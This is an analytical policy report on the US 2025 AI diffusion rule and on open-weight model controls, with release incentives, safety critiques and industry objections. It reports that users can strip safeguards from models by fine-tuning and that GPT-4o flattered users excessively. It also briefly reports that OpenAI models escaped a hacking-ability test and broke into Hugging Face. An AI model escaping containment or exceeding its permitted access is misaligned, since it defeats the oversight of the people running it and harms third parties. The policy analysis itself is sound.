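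The text of the rule supports this objection. BIS required companies that received chips under the licence exception to certify that they would not, without permission, rent out the chips to train 4E091 models for developers from unlisted places. A finished model would be in 4E091 until the developer published it, so a promise to publish might not have satisfied BIS or the company renting out the chips.

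Owning the chips was possible but difficult. According to Harithas, the rule gave each unlisted country an allocation of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other models, through 2027. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a developer using a country's whole allocation would have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. A company with only the 1,700 or so chips it could import without a licence would have needed nearly five years.

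A renter could have solved the problem of proof by publishing in stages. It could post a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, which needed no permission, and then use the exemption for derived models repeatedly. If each release was the best open model and the renter used the best public methods, the total training allowed would grow by a quarter each time, reaching about 3 × 10^26 operations after five further rounds. The renter would never hold a controlled model, and the provider could stop the work if a promised release did not appear.

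Harithas also expected a slower change, in which developers short of chips would learn to train good models with less computation, as DeepSeek had, and could build on Chinese open models without using American infrastructure. The limits on chips would have pushed these developers to train more efficiently, and they would have used other people's open models to avoid the cost of starting from nothing. But the exemption for published models gave a developer no reason to open its own weights if it stayed below 10^26 operations, because it could keep them private and still export them without a licence.

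He proposed that the US compete for the same developers by giving vetted researchers from these countries access to computing power at American universities, and later by certifying open models that met security standards. He thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. The administration dropped it three months later, before other countries had to adapt.

### A model of who gains from release

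Whether it would have been good to reward publication depends on who gains from a release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this. A laboratory has a model that people can use for attack or defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep the model behind an API or other controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
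- publish it at once with safeguards;
- publish it at once with few restrictions.

Commey distinguishes well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. The third group is the many organisations that defend themselves and others. If the laboratory withholds its model, the well-resourced attackers and the defenders look for a substitute, for example by stealing weights, developing their own model or downloading a foreign one. Each group has a constant rate *λ* of finding an adequate substitute, so the chance that it is still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). If immediate release would give the group a capability worth *q*, release adds an expected

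*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to what the group would have had by then. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from a release.

In Commey's baseline, attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack one, so if the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more. Opportunists are the main worry, because a release is almost their only way to get the capability.

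Commey scores each policy by adding up the benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. In the baseline, giving the AI model to selected defenders 1.72 years before publishing it narrowly scores best, at −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and release with few restrictions −1.955. The units have no meaning outside Commey's model, so only the order and the relative gaps matter.

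Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and release with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. Commey chose the ranges of assumptions to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones.

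The model also makes simplifying assumptions, so applying its results to the diffusion rule takes some further reasoning. It assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, that one group's success does not affect another's, and that well-resourced attackers can always remove safeguards. It includes only one laboratory, which has already trained its AI model, and no export licences.

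Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears itself. A licence requirement on closed weights makes staying closed less profitable, which pushes the laboratory towards publishing equally strongly whether the model is dangerous or harmless. Commey shows that laboratories can err in either direction. One that earns its money from exclusive access may withhold a model that would help defenders, and another may publish too readily to weaken a competitor or set a technical standard while other people suffer the misuse. BIS's exemption would have slightly corrected the first mistake and slightly worsened the second.

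The floating threshold is easier to justify. In one of Commey's cases, a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for a model. Withholding the model then deprives defenders without weakening the state, so it is justified only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose. This supports BIS's decision to stop controlling closed models that an open one had overtaken. But Commey defines an adequate substitute for a particular capability, such as finding software flaws, whereas BIS relied on general benchmarks and operation counts. A developer whose open release raised the threshold would also have freed other companies' weights from control, and it had no reason to weigh the consequences.

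The rule was least suited to giving defenders a head start. Suppose an American company wanted to give banks in India and Brazil copies of a powerful model six months before publishing it, so that they could repair their systems. It would have needed a licence to give the banks those copies, but not to publish the model. BIS did not require a licence for API access, so the company could have offered the banks that instead, but an API does not suit every defender. Commey reports that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous agent in July 2026, commercial APIs rejected requests to analyse the attacker's commands. The investigators finished the work by running the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

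A head start helps little if the defenders are slow. In Commey's baseline, a one-year head start has about a 70 percent chance of protecting the chosen defenders before attackers find a substitute. If the defenders take two years on average to protect themselves and the attackers take three months to find a substitute, the chance falls to 11 percent.

### Why developers opened or closed their models

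No open model with a compute estimate appears to have come near 10^26 operations. Even if BIS had enforced the rule, the developers of these models could have kept them private and exported them without a licence under 4E091. Escaping the control therefore can't explain these releases. It could have mattered only to a company that had trained a larger model or was preparing to.

Meta had commercial reasons to publish its Llama models, and it released Llama 3.1 half a year before the rule. According to Commey, Meta argued that businesses want to adapt models, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. It said developers could run Llama 3.1 405B for roughly half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption also benefits Meta. Any company that wants its technology to become a standard has the same incentive to publish, with or without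 export controls.

Meta may since have changed course. *The Open Weight Paradox* mentions reports that it was developing a closed model called Avocado, following concerns that DeepSeek had copied Llama's architecture. The article gives no source for this, so it is weak evidence of Meta's motives. If it is right, Meta was concerned that competitors could learn from its published work, a risk the diffusion rule would have done nothing to reduce.

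OpenAI moved in the other direction while the rule was still expected to take effect. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in March it announced plans for a powerful open model. Despite the timing, the rule seems unlikely to have prompted the release. Training the model, gpt-oss-120b, took only about a twentieth of the operations that would have brought it under control. Releasing it also did not free OpenAI's larger closed models, which continued to earn money through the API. Commey describes the two kinds of model as serving different customers. Some want OpenAI to run and update the model, while others want to keep their data in-house and decide for themselves when the model changes. OpenAI made it practical for customers to run the models themselves by releasing a larger version that runs on a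 single 80-gigabyte chip and a smaller one that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

xAI published Grok 2 in August 2025, after it had already released Grok 3 and Grok 4. By then Grok 2 can have earned little from exclusive access, so *H* was small and xAI gave up little by publishing it. Grok 3 is the only model known to be above the threshold whose developer has promised to publish it. Under the rule, xAI would have had an extra reason to keep that promise, but Musk set the date for the release only in August 2025, three months after the Commerce Department had abandoned enforcement.

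The Chinese laboratories had other reasons to value openness. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a week after BIS announced the rule, too soon for the rule to have caused the release. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries, and Commey treats R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as industrial examples of that policy. The releases fit the policy, but that does not show that the government ordered or paid for them.

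Moonshot AI's release also shows how a developer can publish a model and keep much of the revenue. The company sold access to Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later. It recommends at least 64 AI chips for running the model, so most customers still have to pay someone to run it. This makes *r* larger in the formula, though other companies with enough chips can compete for those customers. American companies have also argued publicly for openness. A letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argues that open weights would widen access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

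The government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 came closer to a real test, because it took effect and was harsher than the 2025 rule. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The diffusion rule would not have restricted API access, but this order led Anthropic to switch the models off for all its customers. Anthropic could not sell access during the shutdown, so by the formula, publishing the weights would have been better if it still earned any revenue from the models afterward.

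Anthropic negotiated instead of publishing its models. It regained permission to serve Mythos 5 to some vetted users on 26 June, and the controls were lifted on 30 June. It had good reason to expect a settlement, and permanently giving up its best models to escape a temporary order would have made little sense. It had also judged Mythos too dangerous for public release. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer with valuable closed models will try to change the terms of a control before giving the models away.

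Customers may react more strongly than developers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access to Anthropic's models. HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for the sudden loss of AI services they depend on. A company that has downloaded an open model doesn't run this risk, whichever country the model comes from.

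## What do safety and security critics object to?

No government order can take a model back from a business or a criminal that has downloaded it. Most safety and security critics raise this problem about open models in general, not about the diffusion rule. Their arguments apply to the rule because BIS exempted every published model, however dangerous, and left the decision to publish entirely to the developer. A separate objection concerns only the floating threshold, which let one company's release remove the controls on another company's closed model.

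### Safeguards that users can remove

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the training survives publication, because whoever runs the model can switch off the filters and nobody can monitor every copy. Further training can then undo the refusals. There are already thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. The paper concludes that enough further training can defeat any safeguard, so technical defences can only make tampering more laborious.

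Many users would lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so the concern in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is highly motivated attackers.

The size of the largest open models gives some protection. Running or retraining one takes expensive hardware and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which develops the open GLM models, jointly produced the framework. But a well-equipped team needs to strip out the safeguards only once, and can then post the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves.

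Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than training a model to refuse, since a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, in one case using less than one percent of the training computation. Another study found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering may also work poorly for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still work with dangerous information that a user supplies.

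Some of the best-documented harm comes from models that BIS would not have controlled even without the exemption. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those models take a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. This is a serious criticism of open weights, but it has little bearing on the 2025 rule.

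### What tests of open models have found

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the American company's first open-weight model, gives recent results on biology. The company tested Beam and twelve other open models on 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, written by specialists with doctorates and released by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 15 possible selections. Each model took the test three times, without tools.

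Kimi K3 scored 59.3 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59 percent. Beam came eighth with 48.5 percent, and the lowest of the thirteen models scored 43.2 percent. SecureBio reports that 33 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. All thirteen models therefore beat the median expert, including gpt-oss-120b, which was far below BIS's threshold.

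The test covers ordinary molecular biology, so a high score does not mean that a model can explain how to make a weapon. Reflection AI also cautions that the test does not show whether a model could complete a laboratory workflow or help a user do one better. A novice given perfect written answers might still fail in the lab. But help with troubleshooting was one of the things BIS feared, and open models now answer troubleshooting questions well.

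The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes more direct tests of the danger. Before an open release, evaluators tested an AI model under Meta's safety framework on public questions, private questions about dual-use work, and private tasks that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. They judged that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of medium-impact chemical or biological weapons spreading to people with low or moderate skill, or of high-impact biological weapons spreading to highly skilled people.

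Reflection AI likewise rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones, but these results are for the model as released and do not show how it would behave after someone retrained it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning, and warns that some might enable acute misuse even with safeguards.

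The evidence of harmful ability is more direct in cybersecurity. Epoch AI successfully attacked Firefox using GLM-5.3, although open models still trail the best closed ones in this field. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to respond by developing safer open models of its own.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Defenders of open release reply that these scores matter only if a release gives attackers something new (the marginal-risk argument). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's pre-release tests, gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as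 gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who had those models would have gained little from OpenAI's release.

Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Three developers had published models nearly as good at this work as OpenAI's best closed model, and no company was watching for misuse of the published models. How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. NTIA's comparison included closed models and search engines. Reflection AI based its rating on "comparable open-weight models", a much easier standard to meet once several such models are public.

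Tse and colleagues warn that if each developer compares its model with the latest open one, small increases in risk can add up without any single release looking dangerous. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by 2 percent relative to the previous one, every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, yet after twenty releases the chance would be about 49 percent higher (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). A fixed baseline, such as what was available at the start of 2025, would expose the trend. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

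Comparing models' abilities also misses some of the risk, because an open model could help attackers even if it were weaker than every closed competitor. Attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses that it shares with similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These weaknesses are harder to find through a closed model alone, because its provider can monitor and restrict the probing.

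The marginal-risk argument is a poor reason to exempt every future release in advance, as BIS did, because it is a good reason to allow a particular release only after someone has made the comparison. BIS did not require any developer to make that comparison.

### A threshold that ignored danger

Someone who strongly favours open weights could still object to the floating threshold. If a developer publishes a powerful model without safety testing and this raises the threshold to 5 × 10^26 operations, 4E091 no longer covers closed models below that level, including any their developers consider too dangerous to publish.

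BIS answers that nobody would bother to steal the weaker model, and this argument is fairly strong when the release is reckless. If the published model gives full help with biological weapons, restricting a model that gives less help protects almost nobody.

The answer is weaker when the open developer has been careful, so the rule would have worked worst after the kind of release that safety critics most want to encourage. The developer could remove the most dangerous biology from the training data before training the same model. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, so the model could score as well on general benchmarks and raise the threshold just as far. The rule would then stop controlling a closed model that had learned the dangerous material, even though no comparable model was public and the closed one would still be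 worth stealing.

BIS could have avoided this by requiring the open model, with its safeguards removed, to match the closed one on tests of dangerous abilities. But attackers could have used the published results to choose which open model to download.

Tse and colleagues would also set a lower limit for open models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse an open model and its developer can do less about it. BIS instead set a limit for closed models and none for open ones.

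### One developer can decide for everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluations found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back.

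The least cautious developer effectively decides for all the others, because one open release is enough to make a capability available to everyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe how one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Their example is Anthropic's warning in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open model R1 the same month, and R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks reported that July.

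The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. Epoch AI's index rates the two models about equally, but general benchmarks do not measure what worried Anthropic, as Özcan and colleagues concede. R1 may have been less useful to a weapons developer than Opus 4, or equally useful. No common standard required anyone to assess R1's usefulness for weapons development before DeepSeek published it.

A simple calculation shows why individual caution helps so little. Suppose *n* laboratories can each build a certain dangerous model, and each independently has a probability *p* of publishing it. The probability that at least one does is

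1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With ten laboratories and *p* at 10 percent, this comes to 65 percent, although each laboratory would probably keep the model private.

Opponents of licensing answer that the US can bind only some of these laboratories. If five are American and a licence requirement stops all five from publishing, the probability that at least one laboratory publishes falls from 65 to 41 percent. But if each of the five foreign laboratories has a 30 percent chance of publishing, the same requirement lowers that probability only from 90 to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories watch each other instead of deciding independently. The effect of a licence requirement depends mainly on how willing foreign developers are to publish models that American ones would withhold.

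The evidence on that point mostly favours the opponents. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open models available in September 2026 were Chinese, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month that the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's closed models. A US licence requirement could still delay the spread of a dangerous capability if American laboratories reached it first. A delay of a few months might give software companies time to fix their products, but it would help less with biological defences, which take longer to build.

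Other governments may also act. Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing the risks of open models an area of mutual interest, because the files spread across borders. If China did restrict its laboratories, a US requirement would cover much more of the remaining risk. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the US cannot risk regulating AI at home because China will not.

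### Release in stages, after testing

Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set risk thresholds and decide how to test for them. Developers could continue to publish most models. If a model crossed a threshold but was valuable to science, they could let verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. They could also offer a sandbox, a protected environment where people can use a model without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

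*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks, proposes a similar division by capability. Developers would suppress a model's ability to get round safety screening, whoever is using it. They could offer other capabilities, such as operating laboratory robots, in tiers. Related proposals would keep the most dual-use capabilities out of widely available models but give accredited researchers access to them.

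The 2025 rule was poorly suited to staged release because, above the threshold, it made sharing weights with vetted foreign researchers harder than publishing them. A government that wanted staged release would have to make sharing easier than publishing.

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and the developer can publish it, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has maliciously altered it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by first offering access through an API or to vetted auditors, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. The developer chooses the zone by considering together where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after the worst plausible modification, and how well society could absorb the harm.

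Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI's researchers still managed to use the model against Firefox in October. A staged release can give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the weights less dangerous when they become public.

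The framework's biggest weakness as a replacement for the rule is that it is voluntary and relies on the developer's judgement. A company eager to publish could place its model in the green zone, and a regulator would find "holistic judgment" far harder to enforce than a count of operations. Still, a leading publisher of open models helped write a framework under which some models should stay private.

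### The limits of a ban

Few prominent critics propose banning open weights altogether. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses that his company has never advocated a ban, SiliconANGLE reports. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which leaves open what should happen to models that have such capabilities.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. An article in Tech Policy Press offers one answer to the first two questions. The government would outlaw only models that had failed a safety assessment, and would enforce the ban against hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The article compares this to gun control,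 which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

Like other controls on published weights, such a ban would do little against a hostile state with its own data centres. It would also need a test that identifies dangerous models before release, and the biology results show that a good score on a written test is far from proof that a model could help someone build a weapon.

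Export controls are an especially awkward way to impose a ban. They would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which an article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. They would also do little about misuse inside the United States, because an American who downloads a model at home to plan an attack has not exported anything. Any broader domestic law would face constitutional limits. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

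Sovereignty is a problem mainly for countries that use open models to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. If the US banned only its own developers from publishing, those countries could turn to Chinese models. To cut off Chinese models too, it would have to act against foreign companies. In July Uren thought the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer by mid-October. Zhou describes a narrower American response that includes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic open models.

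## What do open-source advocates and industry object to?

The diffusion rule let developers publish model weights of any size without a licence, which was almost everything that developers of open-weight models could have wanted. They still had reasons to distrust it, because BIS could change the judgement on which it had based the exemption, and some companies that built private products on open-weight models would have had to count training operations. Sellers of chips and closed models objected more loudly, because the rule restricted what they sold.

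The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 67 public comments when the comment period closed in May 2025. The hosting site Hugging Face lists no comment on this rule among its policy filings, although it had commented seven months earlier on a proposed BIS reporting rule for AI developers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, did not mention model weights in its comment. It objected mainly to the caps on chip sales, which gave India the same allowance as Luxembourg. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule, arguing that limits on chips were slowing Chinese developers.

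### An exemption that BIS could withdraw

Some critics objected to the different treatment of open and closed models. On the day BIS announced the rule, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called regulating only closed weights a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance" (ITIF, 2025). Two months later, in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the trade association TechNet asked the Commerce Department to "remove the regulatory distinction between open and closed source models". TechNet presumably wanted BIS to exempt closed weights too, since it favored looser controls overall, but BIS could also have removed the distinction by controlling open weights.

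Extending the control to open weights would have taken little drafting. The threshold, the licence policy and the list of favoured countries already existed, so BIS would only have had to delete the note that excluded published weights and add an exception to section 734.7, as it had for encryption software and gun files. It could also have acted quickly. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule on the day the comment period ended. If BIS had followed the same schedule for open weights, developers might have had to comply before it answered their objections.

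However, BIS would have faced a First Amendment challenge if it had controlled open weights, and not all supporters of strict controls were asking it to. In *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*, MacKenzie reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged BIS to issue a strong final rule on chips and closed-model weights.

Events in 2026 support the fear of sudden controls but not the idea that the control list was the dangerous first step. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* recounts that on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models. BIS has since stated that it never enforced the diffusion rule, so the licence requirement apparently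 rested on other powers. A developer of open models therefore had reason to worry about a new order whether or not entry 4E091 existed.

### The burden on companies that build on open models

A company that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private had to stay within the limit on further training or keep the total number of training operations below the threshold. It therefore needed records of its own training runs, and perhaps an estimate of how many operations another developer had used to train the original model.

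Most companies could have avoided the second task. The limit was never lower than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so a company that added less than that to a published model was exempt, however much computing the original training had used. It would have needed to look more closely only if it trained heavily on a private model's answers. Based on the computing costs that Steptoe and Lennart Heim gave for 10^26 operations, reaching the minimum limit would cost roughly $18 million to $25 million or more, and few start-ups spend that much to adapt someone else's model.

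Academics had even less to fear from the control on weights. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, warned in a comment on the forum Hacker News that the rule might stifle innovation, "especially for small companies and academic researchers". He also estimated there that reaching 10^26 operations would take more than 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month, and said that as an academic he barely had any computing power, which would put universities far below the threshold.

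The same discussion shows that the threshold did not prevent confusion about the rule. Kanan described the rule as a control on "releasing the weights" of large models, and another user asked whether it covered open source. A third had to quote the passage in which BIS exempted open-weight models. Law firms also gave clients different limits on further training, so a small company without specialist lawyers might have misunderstood the rule and avoided a lawful project.

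The uncertainty was greater for companies with large closed models, which needed official guidance or a ruling to know whether an open release had exempted their models from the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the rule while the government was cutting jobs. It also asked BIS to define "headquartered" and to give companies a way to confirm where a customer's controlling headquarters was. The association was concerned with chips, but exporters of weights needed the same information because the licence policy for weights also depended on where the recipient's parent company was based.

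### A measure that neither side trusted

Kanan mainly objected that BIS had based its threshold on the training methods of the day. Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations a dangerous model required, and developers were already getting better answers by letting models reason for longer after training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also raised algorithmic progress and the focus on pre-training, although the institute supported the rule and wants governments to be able to coordinate a pause in dangerous AI development. The institute also proposed changes to how BIS defined controlled models in relation to open ones.

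MIRI wanted BIS to keep the framework and update it as methods improved, but Kanan wanted the government to abandon thresholds and regulate particular high-risk uses, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical software.

Regulating uses would work for a company that sells a diagnostic tool, since a regulator can inspect the tool and punish the seller. It would help less with stolen weights, because a thief who wants to build weapons will not ask for approval. Another Hacker News user asked Kanan how his approach would work for models that have no single application. Regulators who instead keep counting operations have to revise the threshold often enough to keep up with better training methods, but BIS had promised companies that better methods would not lower it.

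### Would users turn to Chinese models?

ITIF predicted that foreign competitors would use open models to avoid the burdens the rule placed on American developers of closed models. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly warned that complicated rules would push chip customers towards other suppliers, even those with less advanced and less secure technology.

The chip argument is more convincing. Customers of closed models almost never receive the weights, and BIS did not restrict API access, so a Brazilian bank could have kept using an American chatbot. The weight control would have mattered mainly if the bank insisted on running the model itself, or if its local data-centre company was not allowed to host it. A shortage of American chips would have affected everyone in Brazil who wanted to run any large model.

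A comment from the Cato Institute adds that developers learn from how people use their models, so they need customers around the world. This, too, is mostly an argument for keeping APIs open, because a developer can study requests that reach its own servers but learns nothing automatically from someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 is better evidence of displacement, because it led the company to cut off API access. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open Qwen. A leading Japanese laboratory promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Lawfare article treats all three announcements as responses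 to American policy.

The order may have affected the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight. The announcements show that suppliers saw an opportunity, but not how many customers switched. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that start-ups in the US and Europe are shifting to Chinese models, but it also says that Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. The gap was nine points on the Artificial Analysis index, so its size depends on the test. Cheap models that are nearly as good would attract customers even without export controls.

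### Does restriction move risk elsewhere?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper unrelated to the LessWrong article of almost the same name, extends the displacement argument to restrictions on open models. Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering supervised alternatives, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall in proportion.

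His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction:

- US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers will evade a control on chips, but smuggling a chip takes a supplier and a shipment, while anyone can copy a file.
- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking an employer's rules, and the figure combines suspicion with proof.
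- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. They multiplied while governments left open weights largely unrestricted, so the number cannot show what a restriction would do.

Gomes gives no example of a government restricting open weights and users then moving somewhere harder to supervise. His argument also fits controls on closed models better. When someone stops using an American API and downloads a Chinese model, the provider can no longer see their requests. If someone replaces a downloaded American model with a downloaded Chinese one, no provider could see their requests before the switch either, and if they switch to an API instead, they become easier to monitor.

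His argument that open weights are not the only weak point is stronger. In one experiment he cites, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through the company's API on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A restriction on downloads would not have prevented that. However, OpenAI could screen the examples or stop offering fine-tuning, while a developer can do neither once its model is on someone else's computer.

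Gomes would rather put the safeguards in the hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report periodically to an oversight body, so governments could check how people use computing power without restricting the model files. He accepts that chips already in use would remain outside the system for years. Until governments and chip makers build the system, his proposal gives them no way to supervise the open models people are running now.

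### The letter of July 2026

The argument became a public campaign after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which a Moonshot executive had already denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. On the same day nearly 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association asked President Trump not to ban Chinese open models, warning that this would raise their costs and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers.

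On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft later posted on its site. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Four days later, ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

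The letter's signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation methods. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, they want the government to distinguish distillation, a technique every major laboratory uses, from unlawful copying, and to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

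Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves, and Meta and Mistral AI have built their reputations partly on open models. That is a reason to check their claims, especially that open weights help defenders keep up with attackers. The signatories had a recent example in the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose investigators had needed an open model. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of hacking ability. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need open models, but it doesn't show that they gain more from them than attackers do.

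Dario Amodei made that objection in Anthropic's reply on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides want action against unlawful distillation and better tests. They disagree about restricting exports of chips, which Nvidia wants to sell, and about whether open models should face the same testing as closed ones.

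Others argued on behalf of users and American developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, but concedes that nobody can then stop criminals from using it. An August 2026 article in Just Security points out that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to assist with hacking and fraud, while similar American models almost always refused. It adds that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. Brookings also wants those developers to succeed, but considers the greatest threat to be new American policies that would hold them back.

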